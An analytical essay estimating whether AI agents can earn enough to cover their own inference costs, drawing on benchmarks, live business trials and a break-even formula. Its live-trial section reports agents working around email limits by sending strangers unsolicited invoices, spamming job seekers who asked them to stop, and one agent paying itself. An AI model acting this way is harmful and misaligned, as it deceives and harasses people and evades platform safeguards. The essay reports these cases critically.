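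Epoch's results probably somewhat understate how employable the models are, because the test drops tasks that models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. In November, two Claude models reached the level Hong would expect of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre. A self-funding agent would sell its work as a contractor, so an agent running on either model may already be good enough for that task.

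### What changes when the clients are real

Agents don't have to win their own work in any of these tests, so the results leave out the cost of winning each job. On the Remote Labor Index, Opus 4.8 attempted an average of 12 projects for each one it completed successfully. If winning a project cost $10 in bids, the agent would spend $120 on bids for every $600 it earned. Fable 5 attempted 6.3 projects for each success, so it would spend $63 to earn the same amount.

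The tests also supply all the money in advance. An agent that started with $500 and spent the full cap on each project could afford ten projects on Opus 4.8, with a 42% chance of failing them all, but only three on Fable 5, with a 60% chance of failing all three. With a cheap model that cost $3 an attempt, it could try 166 projects.

In these tests, however, a failed project costs only the tokens used, whereas a real client might demand a refund or leave a bad review. If each failure on the Remote Labor Index cost the agent $50 in later income, the amount it could afford to spend on an average attempt would drop from $95 to $53 on Fable 5 and from $50 to $4 on Opus 4.8. The share of projects the $3 model would need to complete to break even would rise from 0.5% to 8.2%, which is about the share Opus 4.8 completed.

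Real clients may be stricter or more lenient than graders. The Remote Labor Index requires work as good as a professional's, but a client who pays $60 instead of $600 might settle for less. At $60 a project, Opus 4.8 would need to satisfy 42% to 83% of clients to cover its cost of $25 to $50 a project, while the model that costs $3 a project would need to satisfy only 5%. Charging less therefore favors the cheap model, even if clients become equally lenient toward both.

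Upwork's own test used 322 jobs that paying clients had posted and that human freelancers had already finished to the client's satisfaction. The company asked expert freelancers to write between 5 and 20 criteria for each job, and work had to meet every critical criterion to count as complete, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Unlike real freelance work, the test excluded clients who never explain what they want, change their minds or refuse to pay for good work. A new agent with no reputation might meet a disproportionate number of these clients.

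Unlike an agent in a test, a real agent can turn work down. If Opus 4.8 attempts all 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index at $50 each, it spends $12,000 and earns $12,000. If it could recognise half of its 220 failures in advance and skip them, it would spend $6,500 for the same income and keep $5,500. Without such foresight, Fable 5 would still lose money at its full cap, despite completing nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. But the models' false reports of success suggest that few agents could predict their failures this well.

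## What happened when agents had to earn real money?

Tests of paid work give agents the jobs, so they don't measure whether an agent would find any on its own. In 2026, several companies gave agents real money and left them to find customers, and a few other agents published their own accounts. Nearly all of these agents lost money.

### One app, one day and $447

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over a working business, GutCheck, an iPhone diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The app had 61 users. The agent had its own computer, an email account, control of the app's code, $350 in cash and no token limit.

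A Chinese news report by 褚 (2026), *GPT-5.6当老板*, gives the agent's full instructions. The company would close unless revenue and users grew substantially, and any cash left at the end would not count. The agent therefore had an incentive to spend its cash rather than save tokens.

The agent began well, checking the accounts and making several useful changes to the code. It then decided that finding users mattered more than engineering, and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach them. Bot detectors kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. The founder of a patients' group gave it permission to advertise on the group's forum. When a bot check blocked the agent there too, he agreed to post the message himself.

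As the deadline approached, the agent paid $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to reward them for buying the app. It also sent unwanted emails to people who had signed up to test the app and changed the price six times in 12 hours, ending at zero. It finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

The agent's cash balance fell by $99.50, exactly the price of the testers. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, so the other $347.50 was presumably inference. That is about $14.50 an hour, or 31 cents for each of the agent's 1,129 tool calls. Paddo's coding sessions cost about the same per round. If the agent had paid for its own tokens, its $350 would have lasted about 19 hours.

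### Seven models with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs then ran a larger trial without a ready-made business. It gave each of seven frontier models $300, a computer, an email address, a way to take card payments and 72 hours to make as much money as it could, according to *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026).

| | GutCheck trial | Seven-model trial |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 24 | 504 |
| Inference | About $347.50 | About $2,800 |
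| Cash spent | $99.50 | $359.80 |
| Inference per agent-hour | $14.50 | $5.60 |
| Inference per tool call | $0.31 | $0.10 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 | $0 |

The only payment that any of the seven agents received was $5 that the one running on Grok 4.5 paid to itself.

The $5.60 average includes a lot of idle time. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its run, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. If the agents were active for less than half the time, each active hour cost more than $11 on average. Bottleneck Labs also stopped two of the runs early, so the total was somewhat below 504 agent-hours.

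The company paid for the tokens separately. If each agent had paid for them out of its $300, the average agent would have run out of money after about 48 hours.

How much each of the seven models lost reveals little about its ability. When no agent earns anything, each one loses what it spends, so an agent can lose less by running on a cheaper model or sitting idle. At the 90 cents per agent-hour calculated earlier for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the inference bill for all seven would have been about $450 instead of $2,800. They would still have lost that $450 and whatever they spent on purchases.

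### Spam and unsolicited invoices

The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audited public code for a fee. It sent free reports to programmers until it hit its email provider's limits, then paid for a second email service, which blocked it after 113 more messages. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, and that these emails didn't count toward the agent's limits. The agent sent strangers 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. Its reasoning records show that it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate sales method.

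The Grok agent offered to rewrite résumés. It collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and wrote to some of them about three times a day. Several told it to stop, and one started a public thread to complain. When it reached its email limit, it also sent invoices totaling $81.

None of this brought in money. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and stopped both agents, so the trial can't show whether some recipients would eventually have paid. The spam also led email providers to cut off the agents' main way of reaching customers.

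The seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. If 3% of visitors bought something, 11 visitors would produce about a third of a sale on average. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about whether the agents' products were any good. One programmer did publicly call the Qwen agent's audit useful, in exchange for getting it free.

### Fifteen businesses and eleven sales

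In December, Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated vending machine, published a trial with stricter rules, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The models could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

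All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing.

SnipVote's AI-written summary, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), reports that only Fable 5.2 earned any revenue, $698 in total, and that it lost an average of $203 per business. The five businesses below, whose results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, also lost an average of $203, so they are almost certainly Fable's.

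| Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
| Total | 11 | $1,013 |

These businesses took in about $63 per sale. They lost $1,013 on $698 of revenue, so they must have spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale. Some of that may have been setup costs, which they had little time to recover in 77 hours.

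The losses probably exclude most inference costs. Astra spent $65 per business on advertising, which leaves $24 of its average loss for everything else, or 31 cents an hour over 77 hours. That is far too little to keep a frontier model working. If inference cost as much per hour as in the seven-model trial, it would add about $430 to the loss on each business.

Even so, strangers paid an AI agent for its work 11 times in just over three days, without spam or a human salesperson. But each sale cost Fable 5.2 about two and a half times what it brought in.

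### A shop with customers next door

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the best-documented agent-run business that made money, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in the first phase and lost money, partly because staff talked it into giving discounts and selling metal cubes far below cost. Anthropic then switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. By the end of the second phase, the shop had expanded to New York and London and rarely had a loss-making week.

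Anthropic changed much more than the model. The agent received a customer database, a better web browser and a record of what it had paid for each item. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better models.

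The shop also had advantages that a self-funding agent would lack. Its customers were Anthropic's own employees, who asked for products by message, so it hardly had to look for buyers. People approved its purchases, stocked its fridges and rescued it from bad deals. Anthropic doesn't report the shop's inference costs, so the profits don't show that the shop could have paid for its own tokens.

Customers outside the company were harder on it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated a version of the vending machine into giving away all its stock, which bankrupted it.

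### Shops and stations open to the public

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of businesses that depend on walk-in customers. One is a San Francisco shop that Claude manages and people staff. According to SFGate, a local news site quoted by Slashdot, the shop's funds fell from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months, and its revenue was far below the cost of its tokens. The shop is in a busy area, but SFGate's reporter found it empty on a sunny afternoon. When a reporter from *IEEE Spectrum* spoke to the clerk an hour into a shift, two people had come in and neither had bought anything.

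A Stockholm café run by an agent on Google's Gemini started better. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April, which is over $120 a day even if the count ran to the end of May. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November it made fewer than ten sales on most days. The early customers may have come for the experiment rather than the coffee.

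Tuutti also reports that on many of those days, the café spent at least as much on tokens as it took in. If each customer spends $6, nine sales bring in $54. A model at a thirtieth of the price could cut a $54 token bill to less than $2, but the café would still have to pay its baristas out of nine sales a day.

Four AI-run internet radio stations earned even less per hour. Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities* lists the models as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each started with $20 and instructions to make a profit. According to Barrett Media's *Andon Labs experiment AI agents aren’t ready for radio* (2026), they took in a total of a few hundred dollars in about six months, and the only real sponsorship was a $45 deal that Gemini arranged. If all four were on air around the clock, they ran for about 17,500 agent-hours. Even $900 would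 then be only 5 cents an hour, while an hour of continuous work on V4.1 Flash costs about 90 cents.

### Agents that publish their accounts

Some agents keep public records of what they spend and earn. These agents are self-selected, and some may exaggerate, but most report earning very little.

| Agent | Period | Costs | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| sami | 79 days | $2,370 | $50 |
| Kai | 79 days | About $220 | About $20 in tips |
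| Tally | 2 days | $0 from its budget | $0 |

The figures for sami, an agent based in Tokyo, come from the title of its *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*. In *What $15 a day buys you*, sami explains that someone else chose and provided its budget. It spends much of its time writing articles, some of them on a platform it built for agents to read each other's work.

Kai is the agent behind *Agent Economics*. Its server costs about $30 a month, and its operator pays about $55 a month for its model. By April 2026 it had received 19,950 satoshis in tips, worth about $20 at $100,000 per bitcoin. Kai had built 38 tools and offered paid services to other agents, but none of the services had a paying user. Most of the model spending went on reading its own records and checking for news.

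Tally is an agent with $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. According to its *A business with nobody at the desk*, it offers a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, so it needs 257 sales. After two days it had 24 visitors and no sales, but it was too early to judge. Tally also found another agent selling similar guides that still reported no revenue after about 200 days. *Building in public with AI agents* (Morpheus, 2026) reports no revenue or sign-ups for a team of three agents that had not yet launched. The team's first product was also a guide to AI agents. These businesses all compete for the small group of people who want to run an agent business themselves.

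*I gave my AI agent $50 and told it to buy its own computer* describes an agent that had to earn $750 for a Mac Mini and, according to its owner, did. On its first day, the agent put a collection of AI prompts online for whatever people wished to pay, including nothing, and one person paid $3.55. The next day, the owner's post about the experiment drew more than 200,000 views on Reddit. Downloads rose from 43 to 156, and eight people paid. Although the agent made the product, its owner found the audience, and the story of the experiment was probably a large part of what people were paying for.

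In 2026, several other agents wrote to researchers who study them, asking for paid work to fund their token budgets. Bronsdon's $8 article came from this group of agents.

### What agent services earn across the market

Individual cases might miss many agents that earn money without publicity. The tracker AgentMarketIndex gives a rough check. It valued 30 days of calls to 96,056 agent services at $74,931, an average of 78 cents per service.

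This figure could be too high or too low. It multiplies calls by list prices, so it would count test calls, discounted calls and an agent's payments to itself as full-price sales, but it leaves out agents that sell through freelance sites or ordinary online shops. Many of the services may be abandoned, and people or companies, rather than agents, may run some of the busy ones.

A few services probably earn much more than the average. But even if the busiest 1% received all the money, each of those 961 services would make about $78 a month, or $2.60 a day. That would pay for almost three hours of continuous work on V4.1 Flash or about eight minutes on Fable 5.2.

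### Did the agents fail at the work or at finding buyers?

Most of these agents reached too few people for the quality of their work to matter. GutCheck's agent improved the app but couldn't get it in front of people, and the seven-model trial ended with 11 visitors. A more capable model would have had the same trouble with some obstacles, since bot detectors and email limits are meant to stop even competent automated senders. An agent that starts with no reputation or audience has few other ways to reach people.

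Capability still seems to matter for selling. Fable 5.2 made 11 sales under rules that banned spam, while GPT-6.2 Astra, also a frontier model, made none. But Astra spent little on advertising, so the difference may come from Astra's caution as much as its ability. No trial compared a frontier model with a model as cheap as V4.1 Flash in the same business.

The agent running the office shop had plenty of customers, but at first it did the work badly. It set poor prices and gave in to pressure, and the shop became profitable only after Anthropic improved both the model and the procedures around it. A better model is worth paying for in a business like that, because every bad decision affects a real sale.

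Trading agents, by contrast, don't have to find customers, because a market will accept their orders. Blockport's *LLM ‘inference tax’ erodes retail Solana bot gains* cites examples from the vendor Agent37 in which cryptocurrency trading agents made about $2 a day and spent about $10 a day on model calls. Agent37 advises using small open-weight models for such narrow decisions. At a thirtieth of the price, the calls would cost about 33 cents a day and leave a profit of $1.67, as long as the small model traded equally well. This is the clearest example of the cost of inference being the main obstacle, although Agent37 has products to sell and a few days of trading profit could easily be luck.

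A large model can earn back its price only once an agent has a paying customer whose job a small model would probably get wrong, so it is an expensive choice for an agent that still has to find customers. If sami's whole bill had been for a model priced like Fable 5.2, the same tokens on V4.1 Flash at off-peak rates would have cost about $35, which its $50 of income would have covered.

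## Is there a break-even capability below the frontier?

The agents in the live trials lost money mostly because they had few customers, so their losses don't show how capable a model must be to break even once it has work. Estimating that requires a formula that combines pay, inference cost, the time horizon and the cost of finding jobs.

### Earnings per hour of work

Suppose an agent sells jobs that would each take a skilled person t hours. Clients pay w dollars per human-equivalent hour, but only for work they accept, and the agent gets one attempt at each job. It spends k dollars on computing per human-equivalent hour and F dollars to win each job. With a constant hazard rate, it succeeds with probability 2^(−t/T), so its average net earnings per hour of work are

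w · 2^(−t/T) − k − F/t

This is the inequality from Qu and colleagues, restated for one hour of work. Here k includes tools, servers and fees, and a separate term covers finding jobs.

A weak model cannot survive by taking only short jobs, even though it succeeds most often on them, because of the last term. The next table uses illustrative values of $20 for w, $1 for k and $10 for F.

| Length of job | Net per hour, T = 30 minutes | Net per hour, T = 2 hours |
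|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −$26.86 | −$22.66 |
| 30 minutes | −$11.00 | −$4.18 |
| 1 hour | −$6.00 | $3.14 |
| 2 hours | −$4.75 | $4.00 |
| 4 hours | −$3.42 | $1.50 |
| 8 hours | −$2.25 | −$1.00 |

A 15-minute job pays $5 and costs $10 to find, so even a perfect model would lose money on it. At these prices, a model that never failed would need jobs longer than about 32 minutes to make a profit. A model with a 30-minute horizon fails more than half of jobs that long, and it loses money on jobs of any length.

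### The lowest horizon that breaks even

For any set of prices there is a lowest viable horizon, at which the best job length earns exactly zero. Two conditions hold there. Earnings are zero, and a slightly longer or shorter job would not improve them:

w · 2^(−t/T) = k + F/t

(ln 2 / T) · w · 2^(−t/T) = F/t²

Writing x for t · ln 2 / T and combining the two conditions gives

(1 − x) · e^(−x) = k/w

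T(lowest) = ln 2 · (F/w) · e^x / x²

The ratio k/w fixes x, and x then gives the horizon. With w at $20 and F at $10, the results are:

| Computing cost per hour of work (k) | Lowest viable horizon | Best job length | Success rate at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.9 hours | 1.4 hours | 37% |
| $1 | 1.1 hours | 1.4 hours | 41% |
| $5 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 57% |
| $10 | 4.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 73% |

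Even if computing is free (k = 0), the lowest viable horizon is about 1.9 times F/w, where F is what the agent pays to find work and w is what clients pay for it. Raising k from $1 to $5 adds less than an hour to the threshold, while doubling F doubles it.

### How the cost of finding work changes the better choice

The same formula shows when a large model earns more than a small one. In another illustrative case, clients pay $50 an hour. The small model has a one-hour horizon and costs $0.80 per hour of work, while the large one has a five-hour horizon and costs $20 an hour. Each takes jobs of the length that earns it the most per hour.

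| Cost of winning a job (F) | Small model: job length, net per hour | Large model: job length, net per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 27 minutes, $24.70 | 54 minutes, $18.60 |
| $12.50 | 47 minutes, $12.30 | 1.5 hours, $12.30 |
| $20 | 1.1 hours, $4.30 | 1.9 hours, $7.90 |
| $30 | 1.6 hours, −$3.00 | 2.5 hours, $3.40 |

The large model becomes the better choice once F exceeds about $12.50. As F rises, both models need longer jobs to spread the cost, and the small model's success rate falls much faster as jobs lengthen. When F is $20, the small model succeeds on 46% of its jobs and the large model on 76%. The small model can break even only while F is below about $25, and the large one while F is below about $39.

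If jobs are scarce, the large model looks better at a lower F. Even when F is only $5, it makes about $17 per job, compared with $11 for the small model.

### Current prices and horizons

The inputs for real models are uncertain, starting with k. The example hour of work cost $0.14 on V4.1 Flash and $4.70 on Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists that model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, with a 90% discount on cached text. At those rates, the same hour would cost about $9.30. But GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5 on a set of coding tests at less than half the cost per task. Since the two models have the same per-token prices, GPT-6 Astra must have used far fewer tokens.

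Reports of actual use vary even more. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a hands-on review that used more than 20 billion tokens, puts the model at under $6 an hour. OpenAI's researchers appear to spend far more. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each day in October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time at list prices, and the average researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. That works out to about $53 per agent-hour, although it mixes a median with an average. If those agents did about four human-equivalent hours of work per agent-hour, as Fable 5.2 did in the earlier example, k would be about $13.

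Projects on the Remote Labor Index paid an average of $24 an hour. F is the least certain input. It was $1 in the invented freelance example, but Fable 5.2's businesses in Andon Labs' trial spent $156 per sale, including some setup costs. The next table gives the lowest viable horizon for a range of values.

| Pay per hour (w) | Cost of winning a job (F) | V4.1 Flash (k = $0.14) | Fable 5.2 (k = $4.70) |
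|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $10 | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| $24 | $1 | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| $24 | $10 | 48 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| $24 | $50 | 4.0 hours | 6.8 hours |
| $24 | $156 | 12 hours | 21 hours |
| $6 | $10 | 3.3 hours | 93 hours |

The earlier estimates put the frontier's horizon on tidy software tasks at about 40 hours and the best open-weight models' at 7 to 13 hours. At $24 an hour, both would easily exceed the threshold if finding a job cost $10 or even $50. If it cost $156, both would be close to it. The jobs would then be so long that each hour of work would cost about twice as much, which would raise Fable's threshold to about 42 hours and V4.1 Flash's to 13.

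### The same calculation with real work

Few clients sell tidy test tasks. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how often agents complete the jobs that its researchers hand them. The Rundown AI gives these success rates for jobs that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Human time for the job | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
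| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October figures imply a horizon of 2.7 to 4 hours if we take the middle of each range and assume a constant hazard. This is roughly a tenth of the frontier's horizon on METR's tasks.

The agent's margin can also be calculated directly from the success rates, without a curve. A three-hour job at $24 an hour pays $72, so at 46% success the agent would earn $33 on average. The tokens would cost about $18 on Fable 5.2, which leaves $15 to pay for finding the job. If k were $13, the tokens would cost $39 and the agent would lose money before spending anything on bids.

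The same job would cost 54 cents on V4.1 Flash. If finding the job cost $10, V4.1 Flash would break even at a 15% success rate and earn as much as Fable at 22%. OpenAI hasn't published a success rate on such jobs for a cheap model. If cheap models trail as far on real work as they seem to on METR's tasks, their horizon would be between 30 and 80 minutes, a range that includes the 48-minute threshold.

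Breaking even would be much harder if clients wanted reliable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The forecast for September is a job length of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's. This implies that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on jobs of up to about 12 minutes, and Google's only on jobs of up to about 9 minutes. At $24 an hour, a 12-minute job pays less than $5.

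OpenAI's researchers may also be harder to satisfy than ordinary clients. They hand over research work that few freelancers could do, and some of it may be impossible, an objection Naam addresses. But unlike most clients, they know what to delegate to an agent and how to write instructions for it.

### Stakenborg's self-supporting pair

The most detailed published model of a self-funding agent gives a far more optimistic result. Margot Stakenborg set out the basic argument in *Agent Economics* in February 2026 (unrelated to the agent Kai's page of the same title). That version concluded that agents would be worth using only on jobs of less than a day, because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the job. Splitting a 24-hour job into four to eight parts cut its cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times.

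Stakenborg then replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve and asked whether an agent could support itself. The calculator *The Economic Anatomy of a Dangerous Autonomous Agent* lists the starting assumptions:

- The horizon is 5 hours, and k in the Weibull curve is 0.7.
- An agent takes 80 steps per hour of work at $0.22 each, which comes to $17.60.
- A skilled person costs $150 an hour.
- A human reviewer needs 20% of the time the job would take a person.

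Stakenborg assumed that horizons double every seven months, which would bring them to 40 hours in November 2027. In this scenario, one agent sells jobs that take a person a week, at the human price of $6,000, and a second agent checks the work. The worker succeeds half the time. The checker would catch 90% of failures if its mistakes were independent of the worker's, but they overlap so much that it catches only 45%. About 64% of what the pair delivers is good, and each delivery costs roughly $1,000. With about nine regular clients, the pair makes $237,000 a month.

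The profit depends on high demand. Stakenborg's margin of $3,923 per delivery implies about 60 deliveries a month, the work of 15 full-time employees. It also implies that clients pay for about half of the bad deliveries, presumably because they don't notice the faults. In the model, a client who notices at least one bad job in a month has a 30% chance of leaving. If nearly every client had such a month, the pair would need two or three new clients each month to keep nine, which the Andon Labs trial suggests would be hard.

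Assuming human prices is equally generous. At the Remote Labor Index's average of $24 an hour, the same week of work would pay $960. Even if clients still paid for 82% of deliveries, as the margin implies, the pair would take in $788 per delivery and spend about $1,000. Cheaper inference now makes up for that loss. Fable 5.2 cost about $9.60 per hour of work on an eight-hour job, and at that rate each delivery would cost about $550. The pair would then make roughly $240 per delivery, before paying to find clients.

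A human reviewer could raise the quality, but would remove most of a small model's price advantage. A reviewer who earned $24 an hour and took 20% of the job's length to check the work would add $4.80 to k. An hour of work would then cost $4.94 with V4.1 Flash and $9.50 with Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2 would cost less than twice as much, instead of 33 times as much.

### Did horizons grow as Stakenborg expected?

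On benchmarks, time horizons grew much faster. The five-hour starting point was about right for Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 was already estimated at 12 hours when it came out in February. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too conservative. The seven-month doubling time was also out of date. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, whereas doubling every seven months gives 3.3-fold. Faisal's report of a doubling every 3.6 months matches the faster rate, and GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about 40 hours, more than a year before Stakenborg's date.

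The level of these horizons is much less certain than their growth. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses another benchmark, with human times predicted by a language model. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate, and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months.

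OpenAI's data from real work fit Stakenborg's assumptions better. The implied horizon nearly doubled between March and October, a doubling time of about seven and a half months, but it was still below five hours in October. At that pace, agents would reach a 40-hour horizon on this kind of work between late 2028 and early 2029. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, in which case the agents themselves improved more slowly. A self-funding agent could also learn to choose its jobs better, but it would gain less from a better model than the trend suggests.

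### The cost of getting started

Stakenborg treats setting up the business as a separate requirement. The agent has to create a credible freelance presence, arrange payments and attract clients, which Stakenborg models as one plan that would take a person 160 hours. With a 40-hour horizon, the pair completes the plan on 16% of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 83%.

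Each attempt costs money before the business has any income. At $9.60 per hour of work, one attempt costs about $1,500, and the pair would need an average of six, or about $9,600 in total. A small model doesn't lower that total. With an eight-hour horizon, V4.1 Flash would cost about $46 per attempt, so an agent with $50 of seed money could afford only one. It would succeed once in about 280 attempts, for an average total of around $13,000.

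*The Economic Anatomy of a Dangerous Autonomous Agent* argues that sharing the plan among several agents makes the odds worse, because each one starts again at the riskiest stage. Dividing the plan into ten parts of 16 hours gives each part a 69% chance of success, but only a 2.6% chance that all ten succeed the first time. The odds are worse only if no one checks the parts. An agent can easily tell whether its website loads or its payment account is open, and repeat only the parts that failed. If it could check every part, it would finish after about 230 hours on average, compared with nearly 1,000 if it had to repeat the whole plan as a single job. So setting up a business is probably easier for an agent than a single 160-hour job.

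Other obstacles don't go away with repetition. Bot detectors and email limits stopped several agents in the live trials, and would probably stop the same agents again. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent with money can still depend on accounts that require proof of identity. If every attempt runs into the same identity check, ten attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

These obstacles may explain why Stakenborg's model now predicts more success than agents have had. If the relevant horizon were METR's, a pair would already have a one-in-six chance of success each time it tried to set up a business, and several should be making millions of dollars a year. None of the agents with published accounts comes close to that. If the horizon on real business tasks is four hours instead, the Weibull curve gives each attempt a chance of about one in 10,000.

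### Where the threshold might lie

Low prices are the first reason to think the threshold lies below the frontier. A model as cheap as V4.1 Flash can fail most of its jobs and still break even, as long as each job costs only a few dollars to find. On tidy software work, the best open-weight models' estimated horizons are at least eight times the length needed to break even if F were $10. An agent also needs only one suitable trade. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved checking on a model's training, but failed 75% of complex programming jobs for the software that runs trained models. A weaker model would presumably do worse on both, but it could do much worse on the checks and still succeed often enough to cover its costs.

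However, an agent has to sell its work as well as do it, and selling may need more capability. The formula uses the same F for every model, but in practice a better model may write more convincing bids, choose better jobs and avoid the mistakes that get an account closed. A weak model may therefore face a higher F as well as a shorter horizon. If finding clients calls for judgement, even frontier models may only just be good enough. Newsroom America reports that when METR's staff graded models' designs for new AI tests, recent models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Designing tests is different from selling a service, but both involve open-ended choices that no program can check.

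Clients can also run cheap models themselves, which favours a high threshold. A client who can run V4.1 Flash for 54 cents has little reason to pay an agent $72 for the same result. Many people will pay extra to avoid setting up and checking an agent, but that premium should shrink as the tools become easier to use. Only work that cheap models can't do would then still pay well, and the threshold would rise whenever those models improved.

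The evidence better supports a separate threshold for each kind of work than a single threshold for all. Horizons are far shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, so a model that easily qualifies for one kind of work may fall far short in another. F varies at least as much. A trading agent pays almost nothing to find someone to trade with, while the agents that started businesses from nothing paid heavily for each sale. Clients also judge success differently, since some run a test and others read every line.

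A cheap model is therefore most likely to cover its costs in markets where clients already post jobs in a standard form, bids cost little and a program can check the result. It would probably fail to do so in businesses that must attract their own customers, as frontier models have so far.

An agent that does not pay for its own computing escapes this calculation altogether.

### Cheaper models and falling pay

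Further price cuts would help expensive models much more than cheap ones. The next table starts from pay of $24 an hour and an F of $10, and shows how the lowest viable horizon would change.

| Change | V4.1 Flash | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| Computing costs halve | 47 minutes | 1.0 hours |
| Computing costs and pay both halve | 1.6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Computing costs, pay and F all halve | 48 minutes | 1.4 hours |

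V4.1 Flash is already so cheap that free tokens would lower its threshold by less than a minute. A better model at the same price would help far more because it would have a longer horizon. If pay halves as computing gets cheaper, that gain disappears, and the threshold rises unless finding work also gets cheaper.

For a cheap model, the break-even threshold is almost inversely proportional to pay. The horizon on real work has been doubling about every seven and a half months, so if cheap models improve at the same pace, pay would have to halve that often to offset their progress. Such a steep fall may be plausible because agents can cut their prices a long way.

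Competition between agents could raise the break-even capability to that of the best cheap model on sale. Suppose anyone can start an agent on an open-weight model with an eight-hour horizon, at V4.1 Flash's prices and with an F of $10. New agents would keep entering the market until pay fell to about $2.70 per human-equivalent hour, when they would only just break even. Models with shorter horizons would then lose money. Fable 5.2 would also lose money on any job the cheap agents could do, because its tokens alone cost $4.70 an hour. It could make money only on jobs too long or too difficult for the cheaper models.
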